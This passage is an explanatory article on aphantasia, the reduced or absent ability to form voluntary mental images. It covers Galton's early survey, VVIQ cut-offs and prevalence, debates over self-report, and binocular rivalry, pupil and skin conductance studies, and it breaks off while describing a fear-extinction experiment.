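# Aphantasia: Thinking, Remembering and Dreaming Without Voluntary Mental Images

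## What is aphantasia, and who counts as having it?

Aphantasia is a marked reduction or absence of voluntary mental imagery. People who have it see normally, but they cannot picture something that is not in front of them, or can do so only faintly. When asked about the table where they ate breakfast, they can often say what was on it, who sat where and what colour the plates were, but they report little or no mental picture of it. In 1880, the English scientist Francis Galton published a hundred men's answers to a question about their breakfast table in *Statistics of Mental Imagery*. The man he ranked last for vividness wrote, "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it."

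That answer distinguishes having an image of the table from knowing what it looks like, which most people treat as the same thing. Another of Galton's correspondents compared his memory of a scene to that of a man who can recite a thousand lines of Sophocles. Such a man can recite the lines without seeing them. People with aphantasia give similar accounts today. In *Behind a dark curtain*, Digard, Schul and Zeman analysed the testimonies of 52 of them in 2026. Some answered questions about how things look and could say only that they "just know".

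Mental imagery is a perception-like representation that is not caused by a matching stimulus. Researchers disagree about whether such a representation must be experienced to count as imagery. *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) gives the common definition of imagery as a quasi-perceptual experience, but it also describes a debate over unconscious imagery, meaning perception-like activity in the brain's sensory areas that functions as an image without being experienced. Imagery can belong to any sense. A tune in the head is auditory imagery, and the imagined feel of velvet is tactile.

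Voluntary imagery is formed on purpose, while involuntary imagery comes without being sought, as in dreams and flashbacks. Some cases fall in between, such as the scenes that come to mind when reading a novel. Object imagery represents how a thing looks, including its colour, texture and shape. Spatial imagery represents where things are and how they are arranged or move. Someone picturing whether a sofa will fit through a door needs spatial imagery but doesn't need to picture the sofa's colour. Propositional thought, such as the thought that the sofa is green, uses neither kind of imagery and states facts in a language-like format without depicting them. A person with no mental images could still have many such thoughts about a breakfast table.

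### How the condition got its name

Galton first questioned friends in science, expecting careful answers. Most of them protested that they knew nothing of mental imagery and thought him fanciful for supposing that the phrase meant anything literal. People he met in general society told him that they did see mental images, and they kept saying so when he cross-questioned them. He then collected written replies and ranked those of 100 men, 19 of them Fellows of the Royal Society, from the most vivid imagery to the faintest. Near the top, one man felt dazzled when he recalled the sun. The man in 98th place remembered how the furniture looked in a room but called his ideas "symbols of facts". The man in 95th place could not visualise at will, though remarkable scenes sometimes came to him between sleeping and waking. He could also draw people and places weeks after seeing them, through an effort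 of memory and trial and error on paper.

Galton concluded from this that scientific men as a class visualise feebly, and he wrote that there was no doubt about it. But by his own admission his hundred men were not a random sample, and he knew of others who could not visualise and had not bothered to reply. The question is still open. Zeman's 2024 review, *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, reports that aphantasia is over-represented among people in mathematical, computing and scientific work, whereas Jin, Hsu and Li (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, call the link with occupation controversial. Another of Galton's observations has held up better. He noted that men who said they had no mental pictures could still give lifelike descriptions of what they had seen, and could even become painters of the rank of Royal Academicians.

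Lifelong absence of imagery then received little attention for more than a century. Interest revived because of one patient, whom Zimmer (2015) described in the New York Times as a 65-year-old retired building inspector. After a coronary angioplasty, a procedure to widen the arteries of the heart, he found that he could no longer summon images. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described the patient, whom they called MX, in *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010). MX rated himself as having almost no imagery, yet he performed normally on standard tests of perception, visual memory and even visual imagery. Brain scans showed ordinary activity while he looked at famous faces. When he tried to imagine, a network towards the back of his brain was less active than in the comparison group, and frontal regions were more active. Zeman's team took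 this to mean that he was solving the task in some other way.

After *Discover* magazine ran an article about MX, more than twenty readers wrote in to say that they recognised themselves in it, except that their condition was lifelong. Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala (2015) sent questionnaires to 21 of them and, in *Lives without imagery*, proposed the name "aphantasia", which adds a negative prefix to *phantasia*, Aristotle's word for the power that presents images to the mind. Twelve reported no voluntary visual imagery, and nine reported substantially reduced imagery. Most had discovered the difference in their teens or twenties, when they realised through conversation or reading that other people's "mind's eye" involved something like seeing. Most also reported some involuntary imagery, in dreams or in waking flashes, which is why the 2015 definition refers specifically to voluntary imagery.

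Zeman and colleagues were cautious about this short letter, which described only 21 volunteers. Nineteen were men, and they suspected that this reflected who reads a science magazine. They were probably right, since Jin and colleagues found no sex difference in the later prevalence studies. Despite the limited data, the name became widely known, and about 20,000 people have since contacted Zeman about their own imagery, according to Scientific American's *Many people don’t see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness*.

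The definition has also shifted slightly. Zeman now describes aphantasia as an absence or near-absence of conscious, wakeful imagery in any of the senses. Some researchers would drop the restriction to voluntary imagery because they find the evidence for preserved involuntary imagery too weak to justify it.

### Where the questionnaire draws the line

Most studies identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. Respondents imagine four scenes: a friend or relative, a sunrise, a familiar shop and a landscape. They rate how vividly they see four details of each scene, such as the sky clearing or a rainbow forming in the sunrise scene. Each of the 16 ratings runs from 1 ("no image at all", when respondents merely know what they have in mind) to 5 (an image as clear and vivid as real seeing), so totals range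 from 16 to 80. Zeman reports that the average in large samples is around 55 to 60.

A score of 16 means the respondent answered "no image at all" sixteen times. Above that, researchers have to choose a cut-off, and two are common. The stricter one counts everyone who scores 23 or below, which includes a person who rates seven details as vague and dim, the second-lowest answer, and has no image of the other nine. The looser one counts everyone who scores 32 or below, and a person who rates all sixteen details as vague and dim scores exactly 32.

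Suppose someone scores 28, with no image for four details and a vague, dim one for the other twelve. A study with the looser cut-off would place this person in its aphantasia group, but one with the stricter cut-off would not. A score of 28 also doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has no image for thirteen details and images as vivid as real seeing for the other three, though that pattern may be rare.

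The choice of cut-off matters most when people with aphantasia do well at a task that images are supposed to help with. If the group includes many people with faint images, they may have used those images to do the task. The looser cut-off allows larger samples, but to show what a mind can do with no images at all, researchers need participants who score at or very near 16.

There is a second reason to prefer the bottom of the scale. Monzel and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably judge how good their imagery is compared with other people's, unless they have none. Two people with the same middling image may in good faith rate it differently, because one thinks it could be sharper and the other thinks it could be worse. People are less likely to differ in this way over whether they have an image at all than over whether it is "vague and dim".

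### How common it is, in which families and in which senses

Prevalence estimates depend heavily on the cut-off, as the studies collected by Jin and colleagues show. One survey by Zeman's group found that 0.7% of people scored 16, meaning they reported no image on any item, and 2.6% scored between 16 and 23. Dance and colleagues, using two separate samples, found that 0.8% scored 16 and 3.9% scored 32 or below. About four in five of the people counted under the cut-off of 32 therefore reported at least a trace of imagery on at least one item.

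Figures from other countries are similar at the looser cut-off but less so at the lowest possible score, 16. Among Brazilian university students, 5.9% scored 32 or below. In a large Japanese sample, 3.6% scored between 17 and 32, close to the other results, but only 0.07% scored 16, roughly a tenth of the share that Zeman's and Dance's groups found. Total absence of imagery may be rarer in Japan, or Japanese respondents may be more reluctant to choose the bottom answer for all sixteen items, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

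In one study of the general adult population, 8.9% of people said they had aphantasia, but the figure fell to 1.5% when the researchers also required a low VVIQ score. The best current estimates are that about 1% of people report no visual imagery and that 3% to 5% report either none or very little, a range given by Monzel and colleagues. The 4% figure in some headlines includes people with very little imagery as well as those with none.

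Aphantasia runs in families. Five of the first 21 people mentioned affected relatives, and according to Scientific American, having a sibling with weak or absent imagery raises a person's chance of it about tenfold. If the starting chance is one in a hundred, about nine in ten of these siblings would still report imagery in the ordinary range. The family pattern doesn't show that genes are responsible, because relatives also share a home and a way of talking about their minds. Jin and colleagues cite a recent study that found no significant genetic association.

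Most people with aphantasia have the congenital form, which here means only that they cannot remember ever having had mental images. Others acquire it, as MX did, and recorded triggers include stroke, brain injury, medical procedures and emotional trauma.

Aphantasia often affects more than visual imagery. Ten of the 21 people in the 2015 letter said their imagery was affected in every sense, and in a later large study cited by Jin and colleagues the share was 54.2%. Other studies have found 34% and 26%. Monzel and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of people with aphantasia lack visual imagery alone, so most also imagine sounds faintly or not at all, or cannot imagine a smell or a touch. The proportions depend on how researchers group people. A cluster analysis by Dawes and colleagues, which grouped participants by their ratings across seven senses, placed around 30% in a purely visual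 group.

Aphantasia may be several conditions. *Invisible variations*, a survey of 6,436 people with unusually weak or unusually vivid imagery, sorted its aphantasic respondents into three subtypes. One group reported extreme difficulty forming imagery in most or all of the senses. A second reported milder difficulty. The third reported weak imagery along with problems remembering their own past, recognising faces or finding their way. These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, so the proportions of each subtype may differ in the general population. Zeman (2025), in *A decade of aphantasia research*, considers it unlikely that aphantasia is a single entity.

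### Can people be trusted about their own images?

Every figure so far depends on people describing an experience that nobody else can inspect. They may use words differently. Two people might have the same faint, fleeting experience when they think of a sunrise, but one calls it an image while the other, who expects an image to be more like a photograph, says there is nothing there. People may also be poor observers of their own minds and get the answer wrong even when they agree on what the words mean.

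Both worries are plausible, and people with aphantasia raise them themselves. Most of the people Digard and colleagues studied had assumed for years that "picture it" was a figure of speech. Some later wondered how much anyone really sees. One, who only thinks about things, was convinced that many people who claim to visualise do the same and mistake it for seeing. Another recalled that they and a fellow student had doubted each other's descriptions, and had accepted them only after ten minutes of close questioning. Galton's scientific friends had similarly doubted him.

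A study of auditory imagery gives the sceptic firmer evidence. In *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*, Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024) tested people who identified as aphantasic on two tasks designed to need auditory imagery, one about musical pitch and one about voices. Most of them said their auditory imagery was badly reduced, yet they did no worse than typical imagers. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that some people may report a deficit they do not have. It could equally mean that the tasks can be done without imagery, as the case of MX suggested for visual tasks.

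MX's case is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people differ only in how they describe their imagery. He was comparing his imagery with what it had been before a heart procedure, which should not have changed what he meant by "see". Some people with lifelong aphantasia can make a similar comparison between the images in their dreams and their lack of imagery when awake. Zeman counts this kind of detail, and the consistency of the accounts, as evidence against the sceptic. It is decent evidence that the reports reflect some difference, but weaker evidence that people describe the difference correctly, because a person can notice that something has changed and still be wrong about what changed.

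Lorenzatti (2026), in *What is aphantasia?*, sets out four possible explanations of the reports:

1. Different use of words: people with aphantasia have ordinary images but do not apply the word "image" to them.
2. Failed introspection: they have ordinary images and misjudge their own experience.
3. Images that cannot be accessed: their brains form images, but the images never reach awareness.
4. No images: their brains do not form them in the first place.

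The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, argues that all four go wrong by treating imagery as one thing that a person either has or lacks. He proposes that people with aphantasia often lack object imagery but keep spatial imagery, and that the VVIQ misses this because it rates all imagery on a single scale of vividness. If he is right, a person could score 16 on the VVIQ, describe their experience accurately, and still be able to mentally rotate a sofa.

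Lorenzatti compares the four explanations with five recent studies of brain activity. He rejects different use of words and failed introspection because the studies found neural differences between people with aphantasia and others. He thinks inaccessible images and absent images are both still plausible and that absent images is the stronger general account, but he concedes that the nature of the neural differences is far from clear. His case rests on measurements that do not depend on how people describe their experience. The search for such measurements began with binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different picture in each eye see the two alternate.

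## Does imagining a pattern change what people with aphantasia see next?

In a typical rivalry display, one eye receives red horizontal stripes and the other blue vertical ones. The brain cannot merge them into one scene, so the viewer usually sees only one set of stripes for a second or so before it switches to the other. Sometimes the viewer sees a patchwork of both.

When the display lasts less than a second, people usually see only one pattern, and small influences can affect which one. For example, people who have just spent several seconds picturing the red stripes are somewhat more likely to see them, an effect psychologists call priming. In 2008 the psychologist Joel Pearson and two colleagues turned priming into a measure of imagery.

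A mental image affects rivalry much as a faint picture does. Keogh, Bergmann and Pearson (2020) note in *Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* that seeing a weak version of a pattern also makes people more likely to see that pattern afterwards, and that longer imagining produces more priming. Pace et al. (2023) explain in *Different mechanisms for supporting mental imagery and perceptual representations* that with real pictures, more contrast increases priming only up to a point. After looking at a clearly visible pattern for several seconds, people become less likely to see it in the rivalry display because their visual system has adapted to it.

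Participants report only what they saw on the screen, so ordinary mental images should affect the result even in people who describe those images differently or don't notice them.

### From a letter cue to a score

Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Why indecisive trials matter*, describe a typical version of the task. The participant wears glasses with differently coloured lenses, so each eye sees only one of two gratings (patches of parallel stripes). Before the trials begin, the researchers adjust the display until the participant is about equally likely to see either grating. Otherwise a person with one dominant eye might see the same colour nearly every time.

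Each trial starts with a white letter shown on a black screen for 750 milliseconds, R for the red grating or B for the blue one. The participant imagines that grating for the next six seconds. The rivalry display then appears for 750 milliseconds, and the participant reports seeing red, blue or a mixture. The letters come in an irregular order, and each appears equally often, so a person who saw red every time would match the letter on only half the trials.

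One trial in eight is a mock trial, in which the screen shows only red or only blue stripes, so there is no rivalry for an image to influence. A participant who imagines blue and then answers "blue" to a red screen has either lost concentration or reported the imagined color instead of the one on the screen. The researchers would have excluded anyone who got more than one mock trial wrong, but none of the 111 participants did, and only three got one wrong.

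The original priming score leaves out the mixed answers. A match is a trial in which the participant saw the pattern they had imagined, and 50% is chance:

priming score = matches ÷ (matches + mismatches)

The 2025 revision keeps the mixed answers and counts each one as half a match:

revised score = (matches + half the mixed answers) ÷ (matches + mismatches + mixed answers)

Suppose a participant completes 40 trials, with 24 matches, 8 mismatches and 8 mixed answers. The original formula gives 24 out of 32, or 75%. The revised one gives 28 out of 40, or 70%. The difference is larger when there are few clear answers. Someone with 6 matches, 2 mismatches and 32 mixed answers would also score 75% by the original formula, based on only eight trials, but 55% by the revised one. Mixed answers move a score towards 50% but never past it.

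Researchers had often handled this problem by excluding people who gave too many mixed answers, for example more than 20%. That limit would have removed 43 of the 111 participants.

In this dataset, people with aphantasia gave about as many mixed answers as the comparison group (22% against 19%), though they might be expected to give more because they have no image to favour either colour. They were more likely to see the same colour as on the previous trial (83% of the time, against 76%). Monzel's team suggest that each display leaves a trace that carries over to the next, and that people with imagery partly disrupt this trace by picturing something between displays.

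### Scores close to chance

In *The blind mind*, Keogh and Pearson (2018) gave the rivalry task to 15 people who identified as having aphantasia. Each completed close to 100 trials, the researchers write in *Blind in the Mind* (Neuroscience News), and trying to imagine a pattern made almost no difference to which one they saw. Keogh and Pearson concluded that these people lacked sensory images, rather than simply being poor at noticing them. On questionnaires, the same people rated their object imagery well below average and their spatial imagery above average, which fits Phillips's proposal.

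The earlier result came from only fifteen volunteers. Keogh and Pearson (2024) updated it in *Revisiting the blind mind* with more than fifty people with aphantasia, and again found evidence that they lacked sensory imagery.

Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues in Bonn found much the same in *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024), a study of personal memory that used the task to check its two groups. The 14 people with aphantasia had an average VVIQ score of 16.6, so faint images are unlikely to have helped many of them. They saw the pattern they had tried to imagine on 52.6% of trials, compared with 61.3% for typical imagers. Only the typical imagers scored significantly above chance (p = 0.005, compared with p = 0.072 for the aphantasia group). The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.027).

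This difference between the groups is better evidence than the aphantasia group's failure to beat chance. A p-value of 0.072 means that if trying to imagine had no effect, a group of this size would average at least this far from 50% about 7% of the time. It doesn't show that the effect is zero. The published average and spread give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 55% for the aphantasia group, so the data are compatible with anything from no priming to priming nearly half as strong as the typical imagers showed.

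### The dispute over vividness

In *Imagery priming of binocular rivalry is not a reliable metric*, Bouyer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2025) doubt that priming can be used to measure imagery. If it could, people with more vivid images should show more priming. The researchers asked participants to detect small visual targets placed in the rival patterns. Participants were better at detecting targets in a pattern they had just imagined, so imagining did affect what they could see. But the size of this advantage did not correlate with how vivid they said their images usually were.

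The team's project description, *Imagery priming of objective probe detection during binocular rivalry*, describes a sample of 80 people from the general population and reports that priming was stronger on trials in which participants rated their image as relatively vivid. This may not support the method, because participants gave these ratings after trying to detect the probe, and someone who had just spotted one may have rated their image as more vivid.

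In the 2025 scoring paper, Monzel and colleagues replied by pooling the studies that Bouyer's team had reviewed. The correlation between rivalry scores and self-reported imagery was 0.29, and it fell to 0.23 when they excluded the most influential study. Squaring these correlations shows that one measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other, or about 5% without that study. The link is probably real but weak. Pearson, who helped develop the task, is an author of both the reply and the excluded study.

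The reply's stronger point is that Bouyer's team had tested only people whose vividness ratings corresponded to about 40 or more on the VVIQ, which excludes everyone with aphantasia. In the scoring paper, 38 of the 111 participants scored 32 or below. Across all 111, the revised priming score explained about 9% of the variation in VVIQ scores, compared with about 6% for the original. A further version, which also used the tendency to see the same colour twice in a row, explained about 13%.

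Even in this last version, scores were almost unrelated to vividness among people with aphantasia, and the relationship among the other 73 narrowly missed statistical significance. Scores vary less within each group, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, much of the overall link seems to come from differences between people with aphantasia and everyone else. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Bouyer's team have good reason to doubt that the task can rank ordinary people by vividness, but their results leave open whether it can separate people with aphantasia from typical imagers on average.

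Monzel's team offer another reason for the weak correlation. If some people have images that they never experience, they could show priming while scoring 16 on the VVIQ. In a simulation built on that assumption, the highest possible correlation was 0.50. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the task harder to check against the questionnaire, because a mismatch could mean either unexperienced images or measurement error.

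### Why one person's score is not a diagnosis

Although the groups differ on average, Monzel's team say that the correlation is too small to classify a single person. The groups' scores overlapped in their 2024 data. Typical imagers averaged 61%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so a typical imager one standard deviation below average would score about 48%, which is lower than the average for people with aphantasia.

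Chance alone can also produce high scores. Suppose a person gives 32 clear answers and imagery has no effect on them, so each answer has a 50% chance of matching the pattern they were asked to imagine. About one in nine such people would still get 20 or more matches, a score of at least 62.5%, which is higher than the typical imagers' average.

Repeating the test helps, but the same person's scores can differ from one session to another. Keogh and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.51 between scores from repeated testing. Much of this random variation averages out in a group, so 15 people can provide useful evidence even though a score of 50% from one person would not show that they have aphantasia.

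### Taking the participant's answer out of the test

The task avoids questions about vividness but still depends on what participants say they saw. A brief rivalry display can be hard to judge, and someone who has been imagining red may be more likely to answer "red" when unsure. People with aphantasia might not have this tendency, since they had no image. The groups' scores would then differ even if their vision had responded the same way.

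Mock trials cannot rule this out, because everyone can tell that a plain red screen is red. Studies may also include too few of them. A reviewer of the manuscript of *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and colleagues, 2022) calculated that each participant had only three mock trials and could get one wrong without being excluded. Someone who gave a biased answer on one of the three could therefore stay in the study.

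Monzel's team acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish a change in vision from a change in willingness to answer. They think a change in vision is more likely, partly because bright light alters the priming effect, which willingness to answer would not easily explain. Bouyer's team found better probe detection, which also suggests a change in vision.

There is also some evidence that people with aphantasia do respond to some influences in rivalry experiments. Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *Attention driven phantom vision*, found that attending to a visual feature affected rivalry in people with aphantasia. They found no such effect from attentional templates, the representations of a target that people hold in mind while preparing to look for it.

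In *Neurodiversity in mental simulation*, Welker, Pető-Plaszkó and colleagues (2025), a research group in Budapest, showed people gratings drifting in opposite directions, one to each eye. People's eyes reflexively follow the drift they currently see, so the researchers could use an eye-tracker to record which grating a person saw without asking.

The participants prepared for the rivalry display in three ways. In one condition, they watched a grating drift in one direction for seven seconds. In the other two, they saw it for two seconds and then either pictured it or thought about its direction without forming a picture. The table gives the share of eye movements that followed this direction during the first 1.5 seconds of clear perception. A share of 50% means the preparation had no effect.

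| Preparation | Low imagery (VVIQ below 48) | Typical imagery (48 to 74) | Very vivid imagery (75 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the grating | 39.9% | 40.9% | 35.0% |
| Trying to picture it | 49.2% | 55.4% | 65.7% |
| Thinking of its direction without a picture | 56.8% | 58.1% | 60.4% |

All three groups became less likely to see a direction they had just watched, so the low-imagery group's visual systems adapted in the usual way. Trying to picture the grating primed the other two groups but had no detectable effect on the low-imagery group. Across all participants, the correlation between this priming and VVIQ scores was 0.38. Participants gave no answers, so a bias towards answering with the imagined pattern cannot explain this result.

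The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that priming measures imagery. If thinking about a direction can influence rivalry without a mental image, a high score doesn't have to come from imagery. Some of the priming in typical imagers may also come from such thoughts. It is also puzzling that people in the low-imagery group got no benefit from trying to picture the grating, since they presumably knew its direction then too. Perhaps the failed attempt took their attention away from the direction.

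This finding needs repeating in people with strictly defined aphantasia. The low-imagery group had only 22 members, and its cut-off of 48 is far above both usual cut-offs. Welker's team combined people with aphantasia and people with milder reductions because too few scored in the lower range. In this group, the effect of thinking without a picture only just reached significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.039), which counts only effects in the predicted direction.

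The link between priming and vividness has held up better. Verebélyi, Welker and colleagues (2026) tested 108 people in the same laboratory with a different imagery questionnaire and found a correlation of 0.33 (*Mental imagery modulates bistable perception in a modality-specific manner*). The quarter of participants with the weakest visual imagery showed less priming than the rest. Imagining a direction affected which grating people saw first but not how long they kept seeing it. A comparable task with sounds produced no imagery priming, so the method may not extend to auditory aphantasia.

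### What a score at chance leaves open

If a group of people with aphantasia shows no priming, the simplest explanation is that they form no sensory image of the grating. Keogh and Pearson take this view, which assumes nothing that the participants do not report. If they are right, longer attempts and more trials would make no difference.

A weak image could give nearly the same result as no image. Since priming depends on how long people imagine, a faint or short-lived image might change the score by only one or two points, too little to detect in a sample of 14. A few people could also show some priming without noticeably changing the average if most showed none. Researchers would need larger groups and enough trials for each person to distinguish a weak image from no image.

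A third possibility is that the brain forms an image, but only at a stage that doesn't affect rivalry. Verebélyi's team describe rivalry as a competition that involves both neurons driven by one eye and representations of whole patterns at later stages of vision. An image can raise the score only by affecting this competition, so a participant whose brain represented the grating only at other stages would score at chance.

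The group results count against two of the explanations that Lorenzatti compared, that people with aphantasia use words differently and that they fail at introspection, because priming would be intact in both cases. The results also count against the idea that people with aphantasia form ordinary sensory images without being aware of them, because those images should affect rivalry too. They do not count against images that are weaker or that remain at another stage of processing.

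The task also tests only the voluntary picturing of coloured stripes. A person could score at chance and still have good spatial imagery or dream in pictures.

Researchers can also look for a weak image by measuring a bodily response that involves no competition between the eyes. Pupils narrow in bright light, and Kay and colleagues found that people's priming scores predicted how much their pupils responded to light they only imagined.

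## Do the bodies of people with aphantasia respond to imagined scenes?

People cannot directly control how their pupils react to light, but pupils respond to more than light. They are smaller when people look at a grey picture of the sun than at an equally bright picture of the moon, and smaller when people read the word "bright" than when they read "dark".

These words and pictures may call up an image of something bright, which affects the pupil much as real light would, or knowing that the thing is bright may be enough. The two explanations are hard to separate in typical imagers because they usually have both the knowledge and the image. People with aphantasia know that the sun is bright but report no image of it. If knowledge is enough, their pupils should narrow as much as anyone's.

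### Imagining bright and dark triangles

In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, Kay and colleagues tested 42 psychology students who reported having imagery and 18 people with aphantasia. On each of 32 trials, participants looked at a grey screen for five seconds and memorised the size, orientation and brightness of either one large triangle or four smaller ones with the same total area. The triangles were white or light grey on bright trials and black or dark grey on dark trials.

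The screen then went black for eight seconds to let after-images fade. When the grey background returned, two beeps signalled the participant to picture the triangles for five seconds while an eye-tracker measured one pupil. The participant then rated the image from 1 (no shape appeared) to 4 (almost like seeing it). The grey background was the same on every trial, so light from the screen could not explain a difference in pupil size while people were imagining.

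The students' pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones (p < 0.0001). The difference was larger on trials where they rated their image as more vivid. It was also larger in students with higher priming scores, with a correlation of 0.62 for single triangles and 0.46 for groups of four. Priming scores were unrelated to how strongly the students' pupils reacted to the real triangles, so the link doesn't come from some students having more reactive pupils.

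The correlation of 0.62 may be somewhat too high. If priming scores were as unstable here as Keogh and colleagues found, even a perfect measure of the same ability would correlate with them at only about 0.71 on average.

In the aphantasia group, pupils reacted normally to the real triangles, but their size did not differ detectably between imagining bright triangles and dark ones (p = 0.67). When imagining a single triangle, 11 of the 18 had pupils that were no smaller for bright triangles than for dark ones, compared with 4 of the 42 students. If imagining had no effect on their pupils, about half the group would have larger pupils for bright triangles by chance.

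The researchers also weighed the evidence for no effect with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured no effect over an effect by 3.18 to 1, so someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of no effect at about 76%. This is moderate evidence, and a study of 18 people could have missed a weak response.

### Were they trying to imagine anything?

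Kay's team argue against the explanation that the aphantasia group didn't try to form images because they believed they couldn't. Pupils widen with mental effort, and the group's pupils were wider when they had to imagine four triangles than when they had to imagine one (p = 0.02). The students showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the group kept the triangles in mind, but weaker evidence that they tried to picture them. Someone could do the same work by silently repeating that there were four triangles pointing left. They might even leave out the brightness, and the researchers never asked participants which triangles they had been imagining. Kay's team acknowledge this gap, but point out that a memory test might encourage typical imagers to rely on words too. If participants did keep the brightness in mind, the result suggests that knowing a triangle is white does not narrow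 the pupil without a mental image.

Age is another possible explanation. The students were 20 years old on average and the people with aphantasia were 36, and pupils become less responsive from about age 40. However, the two groups' pupils reacted similarly to the real triangles, so age is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When the researchers adjusted for age, the groups still differed in their response to imagined brightness, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.033).

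The pupil result is also not fully independent of the priming results. Kay's team confirmed aphantasia by requiring a VVIQ score below 32 and a priming score below 65%. Since students with low priming scores had weaker pupil responses, a group chosen for low priming should have weaker responses too. Every volunteer with aphantasia met both requirements, however, so the rule removed nobody. The priming cutoff was also lenient, since typical imagers in the Bonn memory study averaged below 65% too. Still, the same 18 people supplied both measurements, so anything unusual about them could have affected both.

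Researchers do not yet know how a mental image changes the pupil. Higher brain areas may send signals to the midbrain circuits that control the pupil, and those circuits may then react as if light had entered the eye. Alternatively, the brain may store the pupil's original reaction with the memory of the triangle and repeat it when the person recalls the triangle. The pupil response would then be part of remembering the triangle rather than a reaction to an image of it.

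### Pupils are a poor test for one person

Stories let researchers test imagined brightness without first showing people what they will imagine. In *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling*, Vanbuckhave, Eikner and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 115 people in Norway and the Netherlands. The researchers expected stories about sunny roads or dark tunnels to have a stronger and more reliable effect on pupil size than triangles or single words.

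The effect of imagined brightness on pupil size was weaker than the researchers had hoped. Pupil size did not differ overall between bright and dark passages in 50 people who read them, or between bright and dark stories in another 34 who listened to short recordings. A longer recording, with a bright part and a dark part of about two minutes each, produced the expected difference in a third group of 31 (p = 0.002). When the same 31 people imagined bright and dark scenes of their own choice for 30 seconds, their pupil size did not differ significantly.

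Depending on the task, between 50% and 67% of participants had larger pupils for dark stories than for bright ones. Chance would give about 50%. In the triangle study, about 90% of the students showed the expected difference. The triangles may have worked better because participants had seen them a few seconds earlier, or because their brightness was easier to control than that of a scene in a story.

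In all three experiments, the difference in pupil size depended on how vividly people said they had imagined each story. It was not related to their VVIQ scores in either of the two experiments that included the questionnaire. Kay's team had also found that their students' pupil responses followed vividness from trial to trial but did not correlate with VVIQ scores.

Vanbuckhave and colleagues did not test a separate aphantasia group, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict the finding in the 18 people with aphantasia. They show that a missing pupil response is not enough to identify aphantasia in one person, because many people with ordinary imagery would also lack the response. Researchers need to repeat the triangle task with a larger aphantasia group and a comparison group of the same age.

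### Frightening stories and frightening pictures

Researchers can use pupils to test whether an imagined scene has some of the visual effects of a real one, and sweat to test whether it has some of the emotional effects. Frightened people sweat slightly more, which makes their skin conduct electricity better, and electrodes on the hand can measure the change.

Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, measured skin conductance to test whether images make thoughts more emotional. According to IFLScience's *People with no mind's eye are harder to spook with scary stories*, they compared 22 people with aphantasia and 24 without it. Participants read frightening stories and imagined the events. Skin conductance rose in the comparison group but stayed flat in the aphantasia group. In Scimex's *Imagine your worst nightmare*, Pearson calls this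 by far the biggest difference his laboratory had found between people with aphantasia and the general population.

In a second experiment, participants looked at frightening pictures, and the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. Wicken's team concluded that people with aphantasia have normal bodily reactions to frightening things they can see, and that their skin conductance did not change during the stories because they could not visualise the events.

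This conclusion depends on the picture experiment, because the story result alone could mean that the aphantasia group sweated less at everything. But the picture experiment supports the conclusion less firmly than the story experiment does. Neurocritic (2020) points out in *Traces of Fear in Aphantasia*, a blog post about the preprint, that skin conductance varied a good deal in the picture condition. With such variable data and small groups, the researchers could have missed a moderate reduction in the aphantasia group's response to pictures.

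The flat response to stories could also come from reduced attention. Jin and colleagues report that people with aphantasia feel less engaged by stories and less sympathetic to the characters. They may therefore pay less attention to a frightening story, and attention affects arousal. Imagery would still matter, but by keeping readers interested rather than by producing fear directly. Testing how well participants remembered each story would help separate the two explanations.

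Jin's review describes similar evidence that people with better imagery feel more empathy when they read a description of someone, but not when they see a picture. This fits the idea that imagery matters most when a reader has to construct the scene from words. However, people with aphantasia also seem to have weaker emotional reactions to music, so the difference may not be limited to stories.

Cui, Kong and Zhang (2025), in *The heart's eye*, extended the work to a pleasant emotion. They asked 25 people with very vivid imagery and 25 with aphantasia to imagine romantic scenes, such as meeting a partner after a long separation. Heart rate rose by 5.2 beats per minute in the vivid group and by 1.8 in the aphantasia group.

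This result agrees with Wicken's but adds only a little support. The study had no group with ordinary imagery, so unusually strong reactions in the vivid imagers may account for much of the difference. The researchers also did not measure reactions to romantic films or real encounters, so they could not check whether the aphantasia group reacted less to romance in general. The aphantasia group's heart rate did rise a little, which suggests that a response can be weaker without being absent.

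### Unlearning a fear by thinking about it

If people with aphantasia have no bodily reaction to imagined danger, imaginal exposure, a common treatment for anxiety, might not work for them. In this treatment, patients repeatedly imagine what they fear, in safety, until it frightens them less. The psychologist Peter Lang proposed in 1979 that this works because an image resembles the real thing closely enough to activate the memory behind the fear. *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity* supports part of his idea. People in the study reported more fear, and their skin conductance rose more, when they imagined a picture they had learned to associate with shocks than when they imagined a safe picture.

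Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, tested whether such a fear can fade without images. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. It had three phases on the same day, with an hour's break between them:

1. **Learning the fear.** Participants saw a Christmas bauble and a banana box ten times each. One of the two pictures always ended with an electric shock, which each participant had set beforehand to be unpleasant but tolerable. The other picture never did.
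2. **Imagining the pictures.** Participants heard short descriptions of the two objects and imagined each object ten times, for seven seconds at a time, without any shocks.
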